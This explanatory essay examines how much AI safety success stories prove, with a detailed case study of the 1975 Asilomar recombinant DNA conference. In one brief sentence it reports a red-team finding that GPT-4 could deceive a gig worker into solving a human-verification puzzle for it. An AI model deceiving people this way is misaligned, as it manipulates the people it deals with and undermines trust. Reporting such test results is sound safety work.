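# AI safety's success stories and the evidence behind them

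## What a success story can and cannot show

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. People in the field test models before release, build safeguards into them, limit who may use them, and press governments to require such steps. To argue that these steps are worth taking, they often tell success stories, which are accounts of past events meant to show that a safety practice works. A small number of these stories circulate. Some are about AI companies, while others come from genetics or nuclear physics and are older than the field.

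Judging a claim that a practice worked requires knowing what the practice is being compared with. In July 1974, an American scientific committee called for a halt to many experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. An article circulated by the Center for Genetics and Society says the moratorium was unprecedented, "but it worked". That could mean that researchers stopped the experiments, that the pause gave them time to write rules for safer work, or that it prevented an outbreak of disease. Each reading needs its own comparison, and evidence that researchers stopped would not show that an outbreak would otherwise have occurred.

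### The stories in use

The table below pairs six stories with an example of each in use, from sources with quite different stakes. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, defended its call for a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4 in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and Akhil (2023) wrote for the same campaign in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. MIT Technology Review covered OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early text generator, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied records of software flaws. Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

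| Story | Claim it supports | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975: biologists who had paused recombinant DNA work met to set rules for it | Scientists can stop risky research and resume it safely | Future of Life Institute: answers the question whether anything like an AI pause has happened before |
| Nuclear secrecy, from 1939: physicists kept fission results out of journals | Scientists can keep dangerous knowledge from an enemy | Akhil: presents two 1945 appeals by atomic scientists, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, as relevant today |
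| GPT-2, 2019: OpenAI published weaker versions first | Staged release buys time to look for misuse | MIT Technology Review: reports OpenAI's view that the process was worth repeating |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations | Defenders can repair flaws before attackers get similar tools | Mosk: concludes that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws first |
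| Red-team catches: testers make a system misbehave on purpose and report how | Testing exposes dangerous behaviour | Future of Life Institute: cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could trick a gig worker into solving a "prove you are human" puzzle |
| Companies holding models back | Caution is compatible with commercial success | Amodei: describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed |

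Some of these examples fit loosely. The 1945 appeals concerned how the United States should use the bomb, not the earlier secrecy. The Future of Life Institute cited the GPT-4 test to show that models are dangerous, not that testing prevents harm. Amodei was describing careful building in general, not one withheld model.

Asilomar is the success story that people have cited the longest. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and finds its legacy more in a style of scientific self-government than in the rules it produced. People were still drawing on the history of genetics in October 2026, when Fountain (2026) asked on American public radio, in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, whether AI leaders could follow those scientists' example.

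### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual evidence is evidence about what would have happened without the intervention. No one can observe this directly, since a laboratory either paused or did not. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that there are only two ways to assess a proposed cause when experiments are impossible. One is to imagine the case without the cause and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. The other is to find real cases that are similar in the important respects but lack the cause.

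Fearon's reason is partly arithmetical. Statisticians count degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. A single story with one proposed cause has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom, too few to support any causal conclusion, so the analyst has to add real or imagined cases.

Nobody can check an imagined case. Real cases can mislead too, though less obviously, because they may differ from the original in some way that also affects the outcome. Fearon shows that a comparison of real cases also depends on a counterfactual. The comparison measures the effect of a cause only if the other influences on the outcome would have stayed the same, on the whole, if the cases had swapped places. Random assignment ensures this, within the limits of chance, but without it the researcher has to argue that the condition holds.

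Mosk's study of Claude Mythos Preview compares large American technology firms that had early access to the model with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. It finds that the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the others. Crediting the model with the whole difference assumes that disclosures in the two groups would otherwise have changed at roughly the same rate. That assumption may be wrong, but critics can identify and challenge it because the study makes its comparison explicit, which most success stories do not.

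### Three levels of success

"It worked" can describe success at three levels. At the lowest, people carried out the action, such as pausing, staging a release or running a test. At the next, a measurable stand-in for the harm (a proxy outcome) improved, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks. At the highest, the final outcome improved, meaning that less harm occurred than would have otherwise.

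How successful Asilomar was depends on the level at which it is judged. The scientists did suspend experiments. The conference also appears to have improved general laboratory safety, according to a report by the researcher Katja Grace, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. But Grace also found that the specific dangers that prompted the conference turned out to be effectively nonexistent. If she is right, there was no recombinant DNA disaster for the pause and the rules to prevent, however well people carried them out.

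People can easily mistake evidence at a lower level for evidence at a higher one because the lower levels are much easier to document. A company can publish the date it delayed a model, and a tester can count blocked attacks, but there is no record of attacks that never took place. Proxies are still useful, provided someone has shown that they correlate with the harm.

An action can also matter because it sets a precedent, whether or not it prevented harm at the time. In MIT Technology Review's report, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said the staged release of GPT-2 was of little use in that instance because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might be a useful model for future projects. Asilomar plainly set a precedent. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out that the Future of Life Institute followed its pattern, with an invitation-only conference, a set of principles and then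 a call for a temporary pause. Imitation is evidence that a practice was influential, but it doesn't show that the practice prevented harm.

### Which cases become stories

Someone choosing an example for a speech will pick one that ended well and has a clear moral. Meetings that broke up without agreement and precautions against forgotten dangers make poor anecdotes.

This selection distorts the evidence because success stories come from only one of the four combinations of precaution and outcome, the one in which a precaution was taken and no harm followed. Suppose ten laboratories adopt a precaution and none has an accident. Their clean records would mean much more if thirty of ninety laboratories without the precaution had accidents than if none did. A success story about the ten leaves out that comparison, so it would be the same in either case.

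Success stories rarely come with a denominator, the count of all relevant attempts, successful or not. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* makes a start on one for the genetics precedent by reviewing later efforts modeled on it. These include a conference on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which produced recommendations but apparently no call for a moratorium. The article also considers "quasi-Asilomars", such as the near-universal refusal of scientists in the field to support the cloning of human babies. Even this list, which is friendly to the precedent, shows how much the denominator depends on what counts as an attempt.

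The count is even harder for AI companies. They have reason to announce that they held back a model over safety concerns, but not that they shelved a weak model or skipped a precaution without consequences.

### Wise beforehand, or necessary in the event

A precaution can be wise at the time and turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that a new technique is dangerous, that the danger would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a precaution using up 1 unit would remove it entirely. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 2 units, so it is worth taking. But in 49 cases out of 50, there will have been no danger to prevent. Good judgement would therefore produce a long record of unnecessary precautions, as would excessive timidity.

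Judging a decision separately from its outcome requires asking what people could have known when they made it. MIRI reports that experts disagree about whether the scientists at Asilomar should have known better, given the information they had. The later discovery that the feared dangers were absent cannot settle that dispute, and showing that the decision was wise would not show that it saved anyone. Defenders of a precaution often defend the decision while critics attack the result, so neither side answers the other.

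### Tests for a single case

Historians and political scientists often have to judge causes from a single case, such as the French Revolution. Their main tool is process tracing, which means searching within the case for evidence of whether one event led to another. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes two kinds of test that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named.

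A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if the hypothesis is true. Failing the test rules the hypothesis out, but passing does not confirm it. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that could be present only if the hypothesis is true. Finding that evidence confirms the hypothesis, but failing to find it does not refute it. Evidence that can neither confirm a hypothesis nor rule it out is called a "straw in the wind", and it makes the hypothesis only slightly more or less likely.

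The claim that a precaution prevented a disaster has to pass at least one hoop test, which is that no disaster of that kind occurred. Every success story passes this test. Mahoney adds that passing a hoop test is stronger evidence when the required condition is rare. High female literacy and long female life expectancy are both unusual in very poor places, so finding them in the Indian state of Kerala lends real support to the hypothesis that women there have high status. Years without a catastrophe are common with or without precautions, so passing this test is very weak evidence that a precaution worked.

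Conclusive evidence that a safeguard prevented harm would be a trace that only prevention could leave. A live, dangerous organism caught in a laboratory filter comes close. For an AI model, the equivalent might be a record showing that an attacker asked for help, was refused and then abandoned the plan. The record would have to show the abandonment, because the log would contain the same refusal if the attacker had turned to another model.

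These tests also apply to motives. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks, for a Mythos model it did not intend to release to the public. The stated aim was to let defenders get ahead before similar capabilities spread. *The Day After Mythos* reports a view its writer does not fully accept, that the safety explanation was marketing or cover for a shortage of computing power. A cautious company and one seeking attention might both publish a long system card, so the card is weak evidence of either motive. Internal papers advising against release at a time of ample computing power would be much stronger evidence of caution.

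If an author can adjust an account after every setback, it will pass any test. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* therefore advises that the more an analyst changes a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence, the more important it is to derive new predictions from it and check them. The briefing also covers when failing to find something is evidence that it is absent. Someone who feels in a pocket and finds no coins can be fairly sure there are none. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that it had found no attempts to misuse GPT-2. This is harder to weigh, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the company's monitoring was to notice such attempts.

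Process tracing looks for evidence in the world as it was. Explicit counterfactual reasoning spells out the world as it might have been. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments in 1996, and Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through them:

- state clearly which cause changes and which outcome is at issue
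- use linking assumptions that are compatible with each other and with the imagined change
- rewrite as little established history as possible
- respect well-supported theory
- respect well-supported statistical patterns
- draw out further implications that one can check against real events

The demand for clarity is harder to meet than it looks, because "had there been no X" can describe several different situations. Virmajoki's example is a breakfast of oatmeal. If there had been no oatmeal because the children had finished it, Virmajoki would have eaten bread, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. "Had there been no Asilomar" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that each laboratory carried on as it pleased, that laboratories made their own rules, or that legislators stepped in.

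Checking whether claims are compatible can reveal a different fault. Suppose a company claims that its restraint kept a dangerous capability out of circulation for a year, and also that it had to build the model because rivals were weeks behind. Rivals that close would have limited the delay to weeks, so a year's delay would mean the company was under less pressure to build than it claimed.

Virmajoki accepts the criteria only in part. The rule about minimal rewriting is useful but not universal, Virmajoki argues, because a far-fetched change to history can still reveal a real cause. Tetlock and Belkin worried that every school of thought could supply counterfactuals that suited it. Virmajoki is less worried and would map the several histories that rival theories allow instead of looking for a single answer. That seems the more realistic aim for AI safety, since people who disagree about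 how dangerous a model was will also disagree about what its release would have done.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A laboratory adopts a precaution before it begins a new kind of experiment. An observer considers three possibilities: the hazard is real and the precaution works, there is no hazard, or the hazard is real and the precaution is useless. The experiments go ahead and no harm follows. Under either of the first two possibilities, this outcome was certain. Under the third, the laboratory had a 0.2 chance of avoiding harm by luck.

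Bayes' rule gives the observer's new probabilities. It multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products, here 0.76.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of no harm | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard, precaution works | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 26% |
| No real hazard | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 66% |
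| Real hazard, precaution useless | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 8% |

The good outcome makes it unlikely that the hazard was real and the precaution useless. But the probability of the success story has risen only from 20% to about 26%, while that of "no real hazard" has risen from 50% to about 66%. The chance that the hazard was real has therefore dropped from 50% to about 34%. The ratio between the success story and "no real hazard" is still 2 to 5, because the good outcome was equally likely under both. No number of further harmless years at the same laboratory would change that ratio.

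An observation would change it if that observation were more likely under one of the two possibilities than the other. Suppose a second laboratory runs the same experiments without the precaution, and a real hazard would again cause no harm with probability 0.2. If harm occurs there, "no real hazard" is ruled out and the probability of the success story rises to about 77%. If no harm occurs, the probability of the success story falls to about 7% and that of "no real hazard" rises to about 91%. A direct test of the hazard, say on animals in a sealed room, could also help distinguish the two. So could a record of near misses, provided the precaution demonstrably stopped something that would have caused harm.

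### When little other evidence exists

The best argument for using stories anyway is that the alternatives are unworkable. The harms that worry AI safety researchers most are rare and severe, and some have never happened. Researchers cannot run randomized trials of catastrophic risks, and waiting until there are enough disasters to count would defeat the purpose. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need a great many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Clark said the field had to generate its own evidence where none existed, and the staged release of GPT-2 was an attempt to do so.

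A single case can answer some questions. The Future of Life Institute's questioner asked whether anyone had done something like an AI pause before, and the biologists' documented moratorium of 1974 largely answers that, even if the organisms they feared were harmless. Fountain describes an AI slowdown as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. The moratorium is directly relevant to whether such a problem can be solved, because rival scientists stopped together, although they had much less money at stake than AI companies do now.

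Decisions also do not always require strong evidence. If a precaution costs $1 and fully prevents a loss of $100, it is worth taking whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 100. If a success story raises a careful listener's estimate of that chance from just below 1 in 100 to just above it, the right decision changes, even though the listener still thinks the danger is probably not there.

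## Historical case study: the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. They ended the 1974 moratorium and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research in the field, based its official guidelines on those rules.

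*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the events from archives, interviews and tape recordings of the meeting. Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its guidelines, so his account is well informed but not disinterested.

### From one experiment to national guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to later put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop that June, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour-virus genes into people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step. His group built the hybrid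 molecule in 1972 but did not insert it into the bacteria.

Making such hybrids was slow, skilled work until 1972, when researchers in California found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut this way will join. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described what the enzyme could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, published the request in *Science* that September.

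The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. The committee also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

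Participants at Asilomar quarrelled. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a moratorium but demanded at the meeting that it end. On the third evening, lawyers explained what the scientists might owe if their work harmed anyone. The organisers then stayed up writing a statement. Berg put it to a show of hands just before the meeting closed at noon, and four or five people voted against it.

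A new NIH advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and did not relax the restrictions substantially until the end of 1978. It loosened them further as researchers ran more experiments without harm. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that by then the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

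### Physical and biological containment

The conference adopted two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Scientists should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* lists the resulting levels as minimal, low, moderate and high. The conference's statement also named some experiments that no one should perform yet.

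Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory, for example by having researchers handle it through gloves fixed into a sealed box. Biological containment makes the organism unable to live anywhere else. To make *E. coli* that would starve if it reached a sewer, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, disabled genes so that the bacteria depended on a nutrient that researchers had to supply.

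Using both barriers helps because one may hold when the other fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bacterium has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping and a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving outside. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000.

### Competing memories

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the meeting's fiftieth anniversary. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of the organisers, told them that there are three competing narratives of the original event (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). In one, it is a model of self-governance and ethical responsibility. In another, it harmed scientists by needlessly calling their work into question. In the third, it was an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape regulation.

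The last two could both be true, since rules can be unnecessary for safety and still help keep legislators away. Admirers also credit the conference with different things: preventing a dangerous accident, making laboratories safer, winning public trust, averting legislation and showing that scientists can govern themselves. These claims need different evidence, and the record supports them to very different degrees.

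### Was there an accident to prevent?

Katja Grace's study of whether the conference worked is the most thorough. She interviewed Berg, his fellow organiser David Baltimore, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who did not attend but had been in the field since about that time. She also relied heavily on *Genetic Alchemy*, Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history of the controversy.

Grace asked how closely Asilomar resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI, how successful it was, and what else such efforts could learn from it. Grace found that the risks in both cases were novel and hard to reason about, with little chance to learn safely from mistakes. But many leading biologists were concerned about recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk when Grace was writing. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do. Grace found no sign that they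 were preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away, whereas people working on AI risk mostly were.

Grace found that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, which fits the field's later record. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had performed hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years with no documented hazard to public health.

This record is more informative than most clean records because the rules were later relaxed. Researchers went on to do much of the same work without the original precautions, and still no harm followed. This is close to a comparison of outcomes with and without the precautions, which success stories usually lack, and it counts against the claim that the rules had been preventing a disaster.

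It does not show that every experiment was safe, because the NIH kept restrictions on the most extreme ones. Church told Grace that people can create dangerous organisms by accident, citing a modified mousepox virus that turned out to be more harmful than the original when its makers had expected it to be less harmful. Church still thought a serious accident very unlikely, because someone would have to make a dangerous organism and release it, and the organism would then have to survive in the wild.

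### Would the rules have contained a real hazard?

A precaution against a danger that turned out not to exist might still be a good model if it would have worked against a real danger. Grace considered two imaginary histories to judge whether the Asilomar precautions would have.

In one scenario, everything looks to the scientists as it did in 1975, but the research is about as dangerous as anyone then thought plausible. Grace judged that the rules would have helped somewhat, with the benefit depending on the kind of harm. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm. If a single escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month.

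The disabled bacteria would also have been a weaker barrier than their designers believed. Ordinary *E. coli* in guts and sewers make the nutrient that the disabled strains lack, and release it when they break open. Church and colleagues later found that disabled strains survived when wild *E. coli* were broken open beside them. In the invented example above, if the true chance of survival outside were 1 in 10, the combined risk would be 1 in 1,000, a hundred times what the designers had calculated.

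Grace also imagined a history in which the dangers looked much worse once the scientists examined them. The scientists could then have moved experiments into stricter categories, and they had already shown that they could pause some work and rule out a few experiments. Stopping most of the field would have been a far greater sacrifice. Many participants wanted to get back to work and keep regulators out, and some believed that no one should ever restrict scientific inquiry. Grace did not know whether they would have stopped if they all sensed a danger but had not proven it. Baltimore did not know whether the precautions would have averted a real hazard, and suggested working through specific scenarios.

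Grace named one measurement that could help, how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after Asilomar, but the study did not attempt it. These escapes would be a good proxy outcome because harmless bacteria get out by the same routes as dangerous ones, such as drains and workers' hands. Comparing escape rates at different levels of containment would show how well the rules worked without exposing anyone to a real hazard. It may be impossible to reconstruct the figures now. Krimsky wrote in 2005 that no surveillance programmes had checked whether the organisms infected laboratory workers.

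### Safer laboratories

The argument that laboratory safety improved starts with how bad practice had been. The new techniques attracted biochemists who had little training in handling microbes. They moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths, and they handled viruses on open benches. Berg recalled that people experienced with dangerous microbes were appalled to see students pouring gallons of culture down the drain.

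Berg and Church told Grace that better physical safety was among the conference's most important results. The guidelines required researchers to learn safer methods, and laboratories built better facilities. Church added that these methods were also useful in work on natural pathogens, which already posed more risk than any recombinant version. This benefit did not depend on whether the fears about recombinant organisms were right.

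Some improvement in safety would probably have come without the 1975 conference. Glove boxes already existed, and the NIH had set up a biohazards committee for its own laboratories in 1972. About 100 scientists had also met at Asilomar in January 1973 to discuss the risks of tumour viruses, and that meeting produced safety advice. The 1976 guidelines reached further because laboratories across the country had to follow them to keep their NIH grants.

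It is harder to determine how much the February 1975 meeting contributed to this. Berg's committee had asked the NIH for guidelines seven months earlier, and on the day the committee's recommendations appeared, the NIH's director had promised to act on them promptly. The NIH would probably still have written rules without the meeting, though perhaps different ones. It might have taken much longer to do so if Pollack and the Gordon Conference participants had never raised the alarm. The whole sequence of events therefore deserves more credit for safer practice than the four-day meeting does.

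Nearly all the evidence also comes from the recollections of people with reason to think well of what they did. Berg told Grace that he could not say the guidelines had saved lives, and no one has measured their effect on infections.

### Public trust

In 2004 Berg ranked winning the public's trust as the scientists' top achievement. He argued that they earned it by drawing attention to risks in work they had every incentive to continue. Baltimore remained proud of having involved society in the question.

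Trust seems to have been low over the next few years. Fredrickson describes angry town meetings, attempts to ban the research through the courts, and half a decade of recrimination. The activist group Science for the People sued the NIH for issuing its guidelines without an environmental impact statement. Singer reportedly said she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

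None of this proves that the conference reduced trust. Berg was comparing the actual reaction with what would have happened if someone else had exposed the hazards and accused the scientists of hiding them, which might have been worse. Testing that would require evidence from similar controversies in which the researchers stayed silent. Public trust in science does not seem to have been in crisis beforehand. An editorial about a recent poll, published in the same issue of *Science* as the Gordon Conference letter, found no grounds for "hysterical alarm" about public attitudes to science.

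The public also did not know that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had sought a patent on a key technique, according to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The universities had kept this secret, and Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, argues that if it had come out, people would have seen the scientists' self-regulation as a way of getting rich. If he is right, some of the trust the scientists won depended on the public not knowing about the patent application.

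Hurlbut argues that self-regulation can bring public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but that over the decades it has produced "reactive distrust". Like Berg's, this is a causal claim that needs a comparison to support it. Later suspicion of biotechnology had other possible sources, including commercial interests and religious objections, and it might have grown just as much if legislators had written the rules.

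### Legislation

Participants were open about wanting to avoid outside control. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at the meeting, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the legal experts had warned the scientists to take the lead, or others who knew less and cared less about the research would step in. Congress never passed a law to control recombinant DNA work.

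This fits the claim that the conference averted legislation, but members of Congress drafted bills only after the conference, and Singer was among the scientists who testified against them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month ban on such research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), despite Singer's defence of the NIH guidelines. It later extended the ban to six months and set up a review board with a non-scientist majority. Outside the United States, Britain put its rules under a statutory authority, and by 1991 the European Community was preparing directives that would require its members to pass laws.

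Berg himself offered a rival explanation for the failure of the federal bills. He told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw its commercial prospects. The guidelines may still have helped by giving opponents of legislation something to cite. Stronger evidence would be records showing that members of Congress abandoned the bills because they considered the guidelines sufficient.

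The scientists did get rules that could change quickly. The NIH has modified its guidelines nearly thirty times, which would have been difficult with a statute. But avoiding a law is not obviously a success for everyone else. As Grace points out, that depends on whether scientists or the government should regulate this kind of work.

### Governing themselves

The moratorium is the best evidence that scientists can govern themselves. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists observed it universally, although many disagreed with it and no one could enforce it. Companies also appear to have followed the later guidelines, which did not bind them. Berg thought they did so because they feared that neighbours would picket their laboratories and close them down.

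A smaller attempt at self-restraint was less successful. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share some unusual hybrid viruses with other laboratories unless they agreed to take precautions. The NIH later approved a written agreement for recipients to sign, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not keep to it. These were private promises between researchers, whereas the moratorium had press coverage and the backing of an Academy committee. Publicity is a plausible explanation for the difference, but two cases are too few to establish it.

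In 1975 the scientists committed themselves to specific limits, which the NIH could turn into rules. The 2025 anniversary meeting produced 27 "entreaties", each needing the support of only about a tenth of the participants, and according to Making Science Public, signing one commits nobody to anything. Gathering experts at Asilomar was evidently not enough to reproduce the original result. The 1975 meeting had a single question to settle, a funding agency ready to act on the answer, and a small field. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that very few people were doing such work in 1975, and that cheap, widespread tools now make a repeat hard to imagine.

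Critics mostly accept that the scientists exercised restraint, but object to who made the decisions and what they were willing to consider. Krimsky criticised the choice of participants, most of whom came from disciplines that stood to gain from the research. The organisers invited few people from the health sciences and no one to represent environmental interests. Krimsky also faulted the limits on discussion, the lack of public participation and the handling of dissent, but conceded that the organisers might have lost control of the issue if the process had been more open.

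The record supports some of this. The organisers planned to avoid a vote on the conference statement because they expected to lose. Participants insisted on a vote and the organisers won easily, but they then edited the statement further. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, thought the final report differed significantly from the draft. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the gene-splicing technique with Boyer, said people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it.

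Scientists were also poor judges of the risks of their own experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues readily saw risks in other people's work but not in their own. Pollack described a "shade" that comes over the eyes when a problem affects one's own work, and admitted that he would probably have found a way to stop worrying if he had needed the technique himself. A meeting made up largely of people who want to do the experiments does little to correct this bias.

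Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, extends the criticism beyond the United States. According to the Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Parthasarathy argues that the conference reinforced the idea that only people with relevant scientific expertise should guide regulation, and that physical risk should be the main concern. Scientists were then unprepared for later disputes over genetically modified crops, in which governments and farmers in poorer countries raised questions about patents, economics and colonial history. This criticism concerns the conference as a precedent, so it would apply even if the 1975 safety rules had been perfect.

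Susan Wright, author of the 1994 book *Molecular Politics*, regards the meeting as political from the start. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she argues that its purpose was to support a decision already made, that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions, about future military, industrial and medical uses. The NIH committee was ready to meet the day after the conference closed, which is consistent with her account but is weak evidence of motive, because a funding agency that simply wanted prompt advice might also have prepared a committee.

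### Weapons and the Soviet delegation

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of gene splicing in weapons. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and thought it better to focus on the immediate issue. One working group raised the subject of weapons anyway. It warned that military applications might be the greatest hazard and urged a treaty to ban them.

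The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Baltimore asked American arms control officials whether the convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the parties to the convention agreed in 1980 that it did.

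By then the Soviet Union had been violating its spirit for years. The same article reports that, before Asilomar, the Soviet government had launched a programme called FERMENT to develop biological weapons using recombinant DNA. *Nuclear blindness* describes Biopreparat, a huge Soviet organisation that hid weapons work behind apparently civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. Its missions included using genetic engineering to improve the weapons.

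Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. Their spokesman, A. A. Bayev, said that he and his colleagues agreed with its consensus. Cobb writes that members of this delegation were involved in the secret weapons programme. Cobb does not say which of them took part, when or in what role, so the essay is evidence of a link between the delegation and the programme, but not of any particular member's involvement.

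The Soviet programme weakens the claim that everyone observed the moratorium. The organisers could observe compliance only in open science, where researchers publish their results and talk to colleagues. They had no way to detect whether Soviet laboratories carried out the deferred experiments between July 1974 and February 1975, though there is no evidence here that any did.

The conference agreed careful rules for preventing accidents but did not address the deliberate development of weapons. This omission also limits what one can conclude from the absence of accidents. Grace's finding that the hazards were close to non-existent applies to accidental harm. After the Soviet Union fell, reports emerged that its scientists had engineered microbes to be more infectious and to resist antibiotics and vaccines.

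### What they could have known

A quarter of a century later, Berg conceded that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but said that caution was sensible because they had no data. Baltimore told Grace that opinions in 1975 ranged from almost no risk to great danger, and that the truth lay at the low end of that range. Fredrickson would exclude hindsight entirely, judging the conference without regard to the absence of the predicted hazards or the benefits that followed.

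This is a fair standard, but meeting it requires more than showing that the risk was not zero. Berg said committee members believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none of them could say the risk was zero. Mertz recalled giving up the project because she did not want responsibility for even a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of creating something dangerous. If the danger had been a million deaths, those odds would have meant 10<sup>−24</sup> expected deaths, too few to justify any noticeable sacrifice. The defence works only if people could reasonably have thought the probability was much higher, and no one had a sound way to estimate it.

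Some scientists offered reassuring arguments before and during the conference. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg that nature constantly produces new combinations of DNA, and that any with an advantage would already be widespread. At Asilomar, two British scientists presented evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such points. Scientists dismissed the possibility that the strain could become a dangerous pathogen only in 1977, at a meeting in Falmouth.

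By Fredrickson's own standard, the moratorium is easier to defend than the later restrictions. It lasted seven months, covered only some experiments, and gave people time to examine a technique that had arrived almost without warning. The strict rules stayed largely in place until the end of 1978. That delay can be questioned without hindsight, because scientists at Falmouth had rejected one of the main fears behind the rules at least a year earlier.

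### What the record supports

| Claim | What the record supports | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It prevented a dangerous accident | Probably not, since the accidental hazards appear to have been close to non-existent | Escape rates of harmless organisms, to show whether the rules could have contained a real hazard |
| It improved laboratory safety | Probably, as part of a longer effort, though the evidence is for safer practice and not for fewer infections | Infection records from before and after 1976 |
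| It won public trust | Little beyond the scientists' own belief; years of public conflict followed | Repeated polls, and similar controversies in which scientists stayed silent |
| It averted legislation | Possibly, at the federal level in the United States only; commercial prospects are a rival explanation | Records of why members of Congress dropped their bills |
| It showed that scientists can govern themselves | A small field can pause briefly and agree on rules, with a funder to enforce them and a threat of outside control; not that it will judge its own risks impartially or detect secret work | Comparable attempts in larger, more commercial fields, including those that failed |

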